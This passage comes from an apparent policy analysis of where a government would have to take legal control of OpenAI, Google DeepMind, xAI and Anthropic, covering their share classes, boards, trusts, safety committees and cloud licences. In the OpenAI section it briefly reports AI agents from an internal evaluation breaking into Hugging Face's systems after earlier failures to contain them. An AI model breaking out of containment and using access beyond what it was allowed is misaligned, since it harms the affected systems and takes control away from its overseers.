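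If a government bought every share except the Foundation's, it would hold 74% of OpenAI Group on the October 2025 figures. It could dismiss some directors but could not appoint any. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, describes the rule in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. On a board of nine, the government could dismiss three directors a year, and the Foundation would choose their replacements. If Microsoft refused to sell, the government would have at most 47% and could not dismiss anyone without other shareholders' votes.

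The government could not get around this by having OpenAI Group issue it new voting shares. The memorandum lists six things that OpenAI Group may not do without the Foundation's written approval:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in its charter
- sell its material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and sales of control
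- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares, such as those issued in acquisitions
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

Such rights are a good defence against takeovers. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off an unwanted bid from Elon Musk. The rights would work just as well against a government that tried to buy control.

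The 5% government stake that OpenAI has floated would presumably be ordinary shares, with no right to appoint anyone. A later review by Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said whether the shares would be new or come from existing holders, possibly the Foundation. Even if the Foundation gave up 5% of the company, it would keep its Class N stock and therefore its control of the board.

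Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company intends to keep this arrangement once its shares trade publicly, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm in its first public report that the Class N powers will survive the offering.

### The power to halt a release

The Foundation also has more direct control over the models through its board's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how the whole group develops and deploys them. The memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee can require precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

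The committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had objected.

It is less clear that the committee could stop a model that OpenAI is only training or testing. The memorandum covers "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure it lists is halting a release. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 came from an internal evaluation, so there was no release to halt. The scope of the committee's authority depends on a September 2024 board resolution and the contract with OpenAI Group, neither of which OpenAI has published. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures to contain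 the agents.

OpenAI Group's charter also limits what its own directors may consider. On most matters they weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

This makes a government's decision to stop a model easier to defend in court than a decision to use one. If directors withdrew a profitable model because they considered it dangerous, they could cite the charter to angry shareholders. It would be much harder for them to justify giving an army access to a model over the committee's safety objections, because they would have to explain how this served all of humanity.

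### Are the two boards really separate?

Critics doubt that the Foundation meaningfully controls OpenAI Group, since the two boards have almost the same members. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are mainly loyal to the company, the Foundation's right to dismiss them means nothing, because they would have to dismiss themselves. The Class N stock would then mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

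OpenAI replies that it shares directors on purpose, so that the mission and the business advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remains in control, and called this the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry (Taylor, 2025). As safeguards, the agreement with California requires shared directors to take annual training on the duties they owe to each board, and it set a deadline of late October 2026 for having a second Foundation director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI had not named that person by early September. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a notable OpenAI customer.

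Kolter's two delays are the best public evidence on OpenAI's side, but he is the only director without a dual role. Other evidence favours the critics. The Foundation had no chief executive by September and no visible staff to oversee the company. In the Musk trial, Taylor himself described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety".

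*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by the law professors Eldar and Ørberg, divides businesses under nonprofit control into two kinds. Some, such as Rolex and Novo Nordisk, exist to earn money for the charitable foundations that control them. Others pursue a social mission through the business itself, and the nonprofit keeps control so that investors cannot divert them from it. Eldar and Ørberg put the old OpenAI in the second group, but they note that the 2025 reorganisation seems to move it towards the first, since the nonprofit now owns ordinary equity and plans to spend the proceeds on causes such as medical research.

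The Foundation's legal powers still fit the second kind. It keeps the right to appoint the board and block releases, which a charity that wanted only dividends would hardly need. Taylor's description and the lack of oversight staff look more like the first kind. A government that entered at the Foundation would acquire extensive powers that the current directors may seldom use, and it would probably have to bring its own people to use them.

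Eldar and Ørberg worry mainly that American law does too little to stop outside investors from undermining a nonprofit's mission. They want nonprofit boards to be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the business. A government that had bought OpenAI shares would be an outside investor, whatever its reasons for buying.

### Entering at the Foundation

The Foundation is OpenAI's top company, so entering there comes closest to single point of entry. It has no shareholders to buy out. Its directors choose their own successors, which is why Fried and Reiter count them among their mission guardians. A government would need the current directors to appoint its nominees and step down, a court to remove the directors, or a new law to displace them. A court would presumably want evidence that the directors had breached their duties, and disagreement with government policy is not a breach.

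If the government succeeded, its nominees could replace OpenAI Group's entire board immediately. Most of the nominees could sit on both the Foundation's board and OpenAI Group's, but at least two would have to serve only at the Foundation. Most of OpenAI Group's directors would also have to be independent. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group's board decides which directors are independent, so the nominees might end up judging one another.

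A Foundation board filled by the government might not need to replace anyone to obtain a model. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation reasonable free access to its models, research and employees where the nonprofit's mission requires it. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore make broad demands, although OpenAI presumably agreed to this access with charitable projects in mind, and the arrangements must preserve the value of its intellectual property.

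Charity law would limit what the new directors could do. They would owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, even if they were civil servants on leave from a ministry. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries in court. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, where the Foundation has its headquarters. Either could sue if the new directors ran the Foundation as a branch of the Defense Department. Both are elected state officials who do not answer to the president, so they might well resist a federal takeover.

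The Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The period does not start until the notice includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine it. Delaware's conditions set the same 21-day period for everything except the move. Neither provision gives the attorney general a veto, but three weeks is long enough to prepare a lawsuit and much longer than the weekend in which the FDIC hopes to take over a bank's parent.

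Entering at the Foundation might avoid the delay. California's list does not include replacing the Foundation's directors. If the new directors then appointed a new board at OpenAI Group, the Foundation would still hold the Class N stock, so a lawyer could argue that control had not changed hands. California would probably argue that it had, because different people would be exercising it. Delaware also expects advance notice of significant changes in governance, which could well include this one.

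The Foundation has few people and probably no copy of the weights. Its new directors would have to act through OpenAI Group and the companies below it, and in the end through engineers they had never met.

### November 2023: the board acts and the staff refuse

OpenAI's directors have tried to exercise this kind of control once. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had six members, including Altman, and four of them made the decision, which nobody could overrule. At the time, the nonprofit had what Not For Private Gain calls "management-level" control of the business, which was stronger than its present right to appoint and remove directors.

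Legally, the decision took effect at once, and the board named an interim chief executive the same day. Over the weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job and indicated that his colleagues could follow. By Monday most employees had signed the letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the removal three days earlier. Reuters reported that investors were considering a lawsuit against the board. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

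Eldar and Ørberg cite the turmoil as evidence that a nonprofit struggles to hold a business to a social mission when investors have influence over its managers. That is probably right, but employees also had their own reasons to oppose Altman's removal. Many owned a financial interest in the company and expected to sell some of it soon, and the directors had told them very little about why the removal was necessary. A board with a clear explanation and a credible successor might have kept more of them.

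A government in the same position might press Microsoft not to hire the people who left, but some researchers who would accept a new chief executive would not work for the state. The episode doesn't show whether staff would obey an order to stop a model, because the board never gave one. The board needed hundreds of people to keep working under a leader they didn't want. A shutdown needs only a few people, who might comply even if they planned to resign the following week.

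### Entering at OpenAI Group

A government might prefer to enter one level down, at OpenAI Group, which raises the money and whose board directs the business. If the Foundation agreed, it could appoint the government's nominees to that board or approve a sale, and the 21-day notice would apply to any change of control. If the Foundation refused, the government would need a legal order suspending the Class N votes, much as Germany suspended Rosneft's votes in its German companies.

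A government that wanted to release models or put them to new uses would have to do more than suspend the votes. The Safety and Security Committee's approval right also rests on a contract, which would survive a change of directors. The committee would still belong to the Foundation, which the government had not taken over, and could keep blocking releases. The order would have to suspend that contract too, and probably the one that gives the Foundation free access to models and staff. A government that only wanted to stop a model could leave both contracts in place, and the committee might support the decision.

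The Foundation would also be a formidable opponent. Not For Private Gain puts its stake at close to $200 billion, though the Foundation could not easily turn this into cash while OpenAI remains private. Its directors might have a duty to resist, since control of OpenAI Group is arguably the most important thing the charity owns. The attorneys general could support them. Congress could probably override state charity law, but the Foundation would then have a claim for compensation, which would require valuing its right to appoint OpenAI's board. Nobody has ever bought or sold that right, so it has no market price.

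If Microsoft co-owns OpenAI Global, which sits below OpenAI Group, its agreement with the other owner could let it veto certain decisions there, as such agreements often do. The January filing does not give the terms. An official who had just taken over OpenAI Group should read that agreement before giving any instructions.

### Entering at the operating company

The most direct route is to take control of the company that holds the weights and employs the engineers. If that company is OpCo, an order putting an official in charge of it would bypass four boards or sets of owners, and the official could instruct the engineers on the first day. A compulsory order would not require the consent of the Foundation or the shareholders. A voluntary sale of the weights would require the Foundation's approval, because its approval right extends to material assets held by subsidiaries.

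Charity law would matter less here, at least at first. The weights would belong to a commercial company, and an official in charge of that company would not be a director of the charity. But the Foundation could still sue over the loss of an asset its mission depends on, and the attorneys general could ask what its directors were doing to protect it.

The obvious risk is entering the wrong company. An order naming OpCo would achieve little if OpCo turned out to employ the engineers while another subsidiary owned the weights and a third had signed the computing contracts. The government could compel OpenAI to disclose its structure beforehand, but that would warn the company. The order could also cover every OpenAI company that holds a copy of the model or employs someone who can run it. That would be multiple point of entry, and the official would have to run several companies at once.

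Money would also soon become a problem. OpenAI's computing costs are enormous, and OpenAI Group, not OpCo, sells the shares that help pay for them. Investors who had invested in a company controlled by the Foundation might not put more money into one controlled by a government official. The government would have to pay the bills itself to keep the model running, but it could let them go unpaid after the first few days if it wanted the model off.

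### Microsoft's copies

None of these entries would give the government control over Microsoft, which has its own rights to OpenAI's models. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025). This includes models that an independent panel has verified as AGI, which the older agreement had excluded. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods expire in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. This earlier expiry does not apply to model weights or the code for running models, because the companies did not count them as research methods.

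Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and licences, says Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes Microsoft as its primary cloud partner.

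The government's appointees would inherit this contract, whichever OpenAI company they took control of. They could license the models to others, because Microsoft has lost its exclusivity, but they could not simply end Microsoft's licence. The Safety and Security Committee has authority over the Foundation and its "controlled affiliates", which do not include Microsoft. The committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a new model, which might keep that model out of Microsoft's products. Once Microsoft is running a model in its own data centres, OpenAI can make it stop only if the licence gives OpenAI that right. The companies' announcements about their agreement are a poor guide to whether it does.

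By the test in the previous section, an entry at OpenAI could be enough to run a model if the staff and the cloud firms cooperated, but it would probably not be enough to stop a model that Microsoft already had. The end of exclusivity may add to the problem, because OpenAI can now place its models with other cloud firms, each of which could become another holder. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft complained about OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business but took no legal action.

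If OpenAI's engineers walked out, Microsoft could in principle keep existing models in service, using its own copies and staff who already know how to run them. A government that mainly wanted a working model might then get further by buying the service from Microsoft than by taking over OpenAI. To shut the model down everywhere, Washington would have to send a separate order to Microsoft, which is an American company and subject to US law.

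## Where would control have to pass when the lab sits inside a conglomerate?

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is part of Google, the largest business in Alphabet. Alphabet is a listed company that also owns the driverless-car firm Waymo. This structure is in one way simpler than OpenAI's, because no charity controls Alphabet and no partner like Microsoft is known to own a share of the lab. But Google DeepMind is a division, not a company, so a government could not take control of it directly. It would have to take control of either a company that does many other things or one that contains only part of the lab.

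### Which companies make up Google DeepMind?

A business unit is a group of people who share a boss and a budget, and it need not match a legal entity. A hospital's surgical department, for example, has a head and a budget, but the hospital employs the surgeons and owns the operating tables.

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. In 2023 Google combined it with Google Brain, another of its research teams, to form Google DeepMind. The original British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, continued to exist. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 calls the merger an "internal alignment of priorities" that had no effect on the company's operations.

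Google DeepMind changed again in August 2026, in a restructuring that Nolan (2026) links to delayed models and a string of departures. Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, as head of the unit. He reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and also oversees the Gemini app and the developer teams, according to 9to5Google (2026). A unit's boundaries can move like this without any change in company ownership, so an order that relied on them could be out of date within weeks.

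| Company | Registered in | Known role |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Inc. | United States | Listed parent of the whole group |
| XXVI Holdings Inc. | United States | Holding company that Alphabet put between itself and Google in 2017 |
| Google LLC | United States | Parent, at some remove, of the British DeepMind companies |
| GDM Holding LLC | United States | Co-owner of at least one recent DeepMind patent application |
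| DeepMind Holdings Limited | United Kingdom | Owner of DeepMind Technologies |
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | United Kingdom | Seller of AI research to the rest of the group |
| Google UK Limited | United Kingdom | Seller of marketing and research services to the rest of the group |

The British part of this chain is the easiest to check. The Companies House register, *Persons with significant control*, shows that DeepMind Holdings can appoint and remove the directors of DeepMind Technologies, a power Alphabet itself held until November 2019. The accounts list Google LLC as an intermediate parent but don't show whether other companies stand between it and DeepMind Holdings.

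Alphabet's stock market listing does little to fill the gaps. American rules let a company leave minor subsidiaries out of its annual report. Alphabet's list of subsidiaries for 2025 is a file of about three kilobytes, according to the index page for the SEC's *Form 10-K* (2026), which is enough for only a few names. OpenAI's planned share offering may likewise reveal less about its subsidiaries than outsiders hope.

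### An almost empty company

DeepMind Technologies, the company that bears the lab's name, has no employees. Other Alphabet companies employ its whole workforce and charged it about £1.01 billion for their work in 2024. It sells research to the rest of the group at a price that includes a margin, and these sales made up its entire turnover of £1.33 billion.

The company also owns almost no equipment. Its computers cost £709,000 and now have a book value of zero, and its furniture is worth £176,000. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, an average of roughly 850 kilowatts. That is plausible for offices, whereas a large AI data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts. Its two directors are Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Neither Hassabis nor Kavukcuoglu is on the board.

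The accounts do not name the companies that employ the researchers. Google UK is a reasonable guess for those in London, since it also provides research services to the group, but its governance statement doesn't mention DeepMind's staff. Google LLC presumably employs many of the Americans, particularly those who came from Google Brain.

It is harder still to find out who owns the models. A company that does research under contract usually gives the results to its customer, which suggests that Google LLC or another American company owns Gemini's weights. The trademark listing *GOOGLE DEEPMIND* is consistent with this, because it names Google LLC as the owner of the brand. But the British company has kept some intellectual property. A patent database's page for *DeepMind Technologies Limited* lists hundreds of filings under the British company's name, and one application published in June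 2026 belongs jointly to that company and GDM Holding LLC. Its balance sheet shows no value for any models, but it would show none even if the company owned the weights, because the company treats research as an immediate expense.

The data centres must be elsewhere in the group. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) puts Alphabet's expected spending on AI infrastructure and related projects at about $205 billion for 2026. The public documents don't show which subsidiary owns a given building or chip, and a landlord may own some of them. A government with the power to demand records could find out, but it would need to do so before writing an order that covered less than the whole group.

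### The founders' votes

Alphabet has three classes of share. A Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has none. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 5,868 million Class A, 835 million Class B and 5,527 million Class C shares on 15 July 2026. Class B made up less than 7% of the shares but had 8,350 million of the 14,218 million votes, or 59%.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, own most of the Class B stock, which in recent years has given them slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes. On the July figures, they would keep a joint majority as long as they held about 85% of the class. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists both men among the ten candidates for the board at the June 2026 annual meeting.

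A government that bought every Class A and Class C share would own 93% of Alphabet but only have 41% of the votes. The founders could still elect the board, as in the Tarn example.

The government could not gain a majority of the votes just by buying the founders' shares, because Class B shares generally convert to Class A shares when sold and lose their extra votes. If every Class B holder sold to the government, it would have 835 million of the remaining 6,703 million votes, or about 12%. It would need another 2.5 billion Class A shares to reach a majority, though the founders could no longer outvote it.

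Compulsion would be quicker. An order could suspend the founders' votes, as at Rosneft Deutschland, but it would have to apply to their shares in Alphabet, because Page and Brin control Google DeepMind by electing Alphabet's board. If a state took over only DeepMind Technologies, or even Google LLC, the founders would still control Alphabet, which could sue, withdraw its money and direct the rest of the group.

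### Entering at Alphabet

Suppose an American order puts officials in charge of Alphabet and suspends the founders' votes. The officials can instruct Pichai, who instructs Kavukcuoglu, who instructs the people who train and run Gemini. This chain is short because managers at Google give orders across company boundaries every day. It hardly matters which subsidiary employs an engineer or owns a server, since Alphabet controls the subsidiaries. Taking control at the parent in this way is single point of entry, and it suits a centrally managed group for much the same reason it suits an integrated bank.

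Money would be less of a problem than at OpenAI, because Google's existing businesses are very profitable and the officials could pay for computers and staff without asking investors for more. But Alphabet (2026) reported that it raised $24.8 billion from unsecured notes in November 2025, and lenders might hesitate or charge more if the group were under government control.

A few copies of Google's models would remain outside the state's control. Google has published the weights of its smaller Gemma models, which anyone can download, and it lets some customers run Gemini on equipment in their own buildings. Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its own models on Gemini. State officials in control of Alphabet would have only contract rights against these customers. Alphabet's foreign subsidiaries might also resist if their governments backed them, as Nexperia's Chinese factories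 did.

The bigger difficulty is that the state would acquire much more than the lab. Alphabet calls itself "a collection of businesses" in its 2025 annual report (*Item 1. Business*) and reports them in three segments.

| Segment | What it includes | Revenue in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | Search, advertising, YouTube, Android and consumer devices | $343 billion | 85% |
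| Google Cloud | Computing and office software for organisations | $59 billion | 15% |
| Other Bets | Waymo and other businesses outside Google | $1.5 billion | Under 1% |

Alphabet's accounts do not report Google DeepMind separately. Alphabet runs some of its AI research centrally, in support of all three of its segments. The closest public figure for the lab's size is the 2024 turnover of its British company, which equals about half a per cent of Alphabet's revenue that year. This turnover is a poor measure of size because it is an internal charge and excludes the lab's American side. It reflects the lab's importance even less well, because Gemini now helps to run products in the two large segments.

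If a government took control of Alphabet to deal with one dangerous model, it would also control Google Search, which much of the world uses, and YouTube, where many people watch political news. Even if officials left both alone, voters and foreign governments would have reason to doubt that they had. The officials would also be responsible for Android phones in countries that had no part in the decision, and they would take over Google's stake in Anthropic, a rival lab. Alphabet's shareholders could claim compensation for a company worth trillions of dollars, even though the government did not want most of it.

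A narrower order might avoid some of this by leaving the founders' board in place and giving an official the final say over AI models alone, much like the Dutch minister's veto at Nexperia. But someone would have to determine which decisions were about AI. Gemini writes answers in Google Search and works inside Android and Google's office software, so an official who switched it off would change all of these products at once. Decisions about chips would also affect the cloud business, because a chip that trains a model could serve cloud customers instead. Splitting off the AI business first, as Senator Sanders's bill would require, could be harder at Google than the takeover itself.

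### Entering at Google LLC

Taking control of Google LLC instead of Alphabet would narrow the takeover only slightly. The state would leave out Waymo and the other small ventures but take businesses that earn more than 99% of Alphabet's revenue. (Segments are accounting categories, so a few assets may belong to different companies than the table suggests.) Google LLC probably owns much of what a government would want, and it is the parent of the British companies, so its new managers could direct most of Google DeepMind.

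Officials might first have to find out how to take charge of an American limited liability company (LLC). An LLC needs no board of directors, and a private agreement between the company and its owners usually sets out who runs it.

They would also create a powerful opponent. Page and Brin would still control Alphabet, whose shares would have lost almost everything that made them valuable. Alphabet's noteholders, who had lent to a parent that relied on Google's profits, would want to know whether those profits could still reach it. Pichai would answer to the state's appointees as head of Google and to the founders' board as head of Alphabet. A similar split set Silicon Valley Bank's receiver against the bank's parent.

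Google's employees receive part of their pay in Alphabet shares, and a takeover that cut Google off from Alphabet would make those shares nearly worthless. The state would have to replace that part of their pay before the researchers began to leave. Entry at Alphabet could also lower the share price, but the shares would still represent the whole business.

There is therefore little reason to name Google LLC alone. Naming it as well as Alphabet might save a day or two, because the officials could instruct Google's managers directly before replacing the people above them.

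### Entering at the British company

The British government has no direct authority over Alphabet as a company, although Alphabet does a great deal of business in Britain. If it wanted control of Google DeepMind, it might start with DeepMind Technologies, which shares the lab's name and has a London address.

An official who took charge there could replace the two directors and would control the company's single share, but would depend for money on the group that the company had just left. The company's largest asset would be £459 million that other Alphabet companies owed it at the end of 2024, partly through a pool in which the group shares its cash. All its customers would also be Alphabet companies, which could stop buying. Google LLC has promised to support the company financially, but for a minimum of only twelve months from the approval of each year's accounts.

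The staff would be free to ignore the new management, since other companies employ them. The company's accounts list its reliance on the rest of the group "to provide talent" as a risk. In the invented example of Lab L and Service Company S, the state at least got a copy of the model by entering L alone, but DeepMind Technologies may not have a copy.

Britain could get further by entering whichever company employs the London researchers. It would then employ many people who know how to build Gemini, but Google could cut off their access from California within minutes. The American researchers, the main data centres and most copies of the weights would remain outside British control. Britain could also use a direct order to switch off the machines in a data centre on its territory, but Google could serve its customers from another country.

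An entry must bind every holder of what the state needs. Entry at the British company would probably not meet that test for running Gemini, and it would certainly not meet it for stopping Gemini everywhere. It could disrupt the lab's research, which might give Britain some bargaining power. The American government has no reason to start there, because it can reach anything the British company has through Alphabet.

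### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's managers spent years trying to give the lab a legal structure of its own. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on the negotiations. The managers proposed, among other things, a partial spin-out and the kind of legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control such a powerful technology. Google replied that independence made no sense after all the money it had put into the lab, and the talks ended in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

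British company records contain a possible trace of the plan. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED* lists a research company of that name, registered on 30 August 2019 and since dissolved. It was a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and is a form British charities often use. Its registration number is 205 away from that of DeepMind Holdings, so the two companies probably date from the same day. Two months later, DeepMind Holdings became the parent of DeepMind Technologies. Google may have been preparing a structure that would let the lab leave, but neither record includes a reason, and companies set up subsidiaries for many purposes.

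Had DeepMind become a company without shareholders, a state that entered Alphabet could not have replaced the lab's directors. It could have influenced the lab only through Google's contracts with it, and would have needed a second entry, at the lab itself, to control the people who made the models. But the lab would have been worth entering, because it would presumably have employed its own researchers, owned its own weights and kept accounts that showed what it needed to survive. A government could have taken it over without also taking over Google's search business, and any compensation would have been far smaller than for Alphabet.

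The lab would still have needed Google's computers, and Google would probably have insisted on keeping a licence to use the models. If a state had entered the lab alone, Google might therefore have held the position that Microsoft has at OpenAI. The state would have needed Google's cooperation to run a model. To stop a model everywhere, it would have needed either a strong licence or an order to Google.

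A partial spin-out would have changed less. If Alphabet had kept most of the votes, a state that took control of Alphabet would still have controlled the lab, but the new outside shareholders could have sued over instructions that harmed their investment.

Independence would also have shifted power over DeepMind from the US government to the British one. At present the US government can reach DeepMind's British companies through Alphabet. If DeepMind had been independent, Britain would have been the state able to take control of it directly, and the US government could have put pressure on it mainly through the American companies that supplied its chips and computing. The end of the talks in 2021 closed off what might have been a useful point of entry for Britain.

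### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, also belongs to a much larger group. It merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it for shares in February 2026. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, finds this strange given Musk's old fear that a big corporation would control AI.

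xAI joined SpaceX as a subsidiary. It is less clear whether a separate company still holds the models, since people now often call the business SpaceX's AI division. If the subsidiary remains, a state could enter it alone but might acquire a social network as well. If SpaceX has absorbed it, the state would have to enter SpaceX or force it to separate the AI business first.

Musk has a stronger hold on SpaceX than Google's founders have on Alphabet. Before the merger he had more than three-quarters of SpaceX's votes with less than half of its equity, though new shares have since changed the exact figures. An order against xAI would not affect his votes in SpaceX, just as an order against DeepMind Technologies would leave Page and Brin in control of Alphabet.

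The US government also depends on SpaceX, which carries NASA's astronauts on its Dragon spacecraft, launches military satellites and provides communications through Starlink. During a quarrel with President Trump in June 2025, Musk said that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, then withdrew the threat within hours. A government that took control of only xAI would have to expect similar threats from a parent company it could not easily replace.

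Entry at SpaceX would remove Musk's power to make them, but officials would then be responsible for rockets and satellites as well as an AI model, and engineers in all three businesses might quit. Washington may prefer to use the influence it already has. SpaceX earns a lot from government contracts and needs federal licences to launch, so officials could ask for changes to Grok without taking control of any company. Musk could resist by pointing out that the government needs SpaceX for its next crewed flight.

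## Where would control have to pass at Anthropic, with its trust, founders and cloud investors?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has no single holder that can appoint its whole board, as OpenAI's Foundation can. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the company's seven founders control most of the other shareholder votes. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stakes, but they supply many of Anthropic's computers and sell Claude to their own customers.

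Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. To do so, it had to publish a lot of information of the kind that OpenAI still keeps confidential. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 17 November describe the same five classes of share.

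### Five classes of share

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
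| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers matters put to all Anthropic shareholders, such as a merger, and the election of only those directors whom the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the Trust's power to the founders' 50.1% as though both were percentages of one vote.

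The founders' votes have little to do with how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The seven founders together therefore own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but neither those gifts nor any new shares that Anthropic sells will affect the F share.

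A government that bought every Class A share, including the founders', would therefore have 49.9% of the general vote and could not normally elect any directors. At Alphabet, buying out the founders would at least cancel their extra votes.

The exception is when a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the F share. Its votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a government with most of the Class A shares would win. A government could hardly rely on this, because founders who disagreed on other matters might still unite to keep it out.

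### Who chooses the seven directors?

The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the general vote has filled the other three since the share offering. In October 2026 the Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter. The other directors were the founders Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, along with the investor Yasmin Razavi.

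The Trust has five seats, one of which was also vacant in October. Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs it. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company.

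Anthropic told investors that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes, so they have to act through the directors they elect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, therefore overstated the Trust's direct power when it reported, shortly before the filing, that the Trust could stop company decisions. The trustees may at least hear of a decision in time, because the charter in force in early October required Anthropic to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model and before a majority of its shares changed hands.

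The board also has a check on the Trust. One of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the Trust appoints someone to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. TechCrunch reported this check, as summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

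### Who can change the Trust's powers?

Most published answers to this question predate the share offering. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the Trust's rights:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders, meaning some proportion well above half, could act without the trustees. The required proportion would rise over time.

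Critics focused on the shareholders' power to act alone. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* analyzed an earlier charter and found that it gave the Trust some protection. At least 75% of the board had to approve any charter amendment that changed the Trust, so the Trust's appointees could block one once they held most of the seats. But the trust agreement, a separate document, was still secret.

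These accounts are now a poor guide to who could overrule the trustees. The agreement between trustees and directors stopped being an option once the Trust could elect a majority of the board. As loops found, under the charter in force in early October, shareholders could convert the T share into an ordinary share only with the Trust's consent. Any way of ending the Trust's powers against its will therefore had to be in the trust agreement.

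Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic has since filed that agreement and the founders' agreement among the 33 exhibits to its prospectus. A government's lawyers would need to take the current threshold from that filing, since even the 2023 version was due to change over time.

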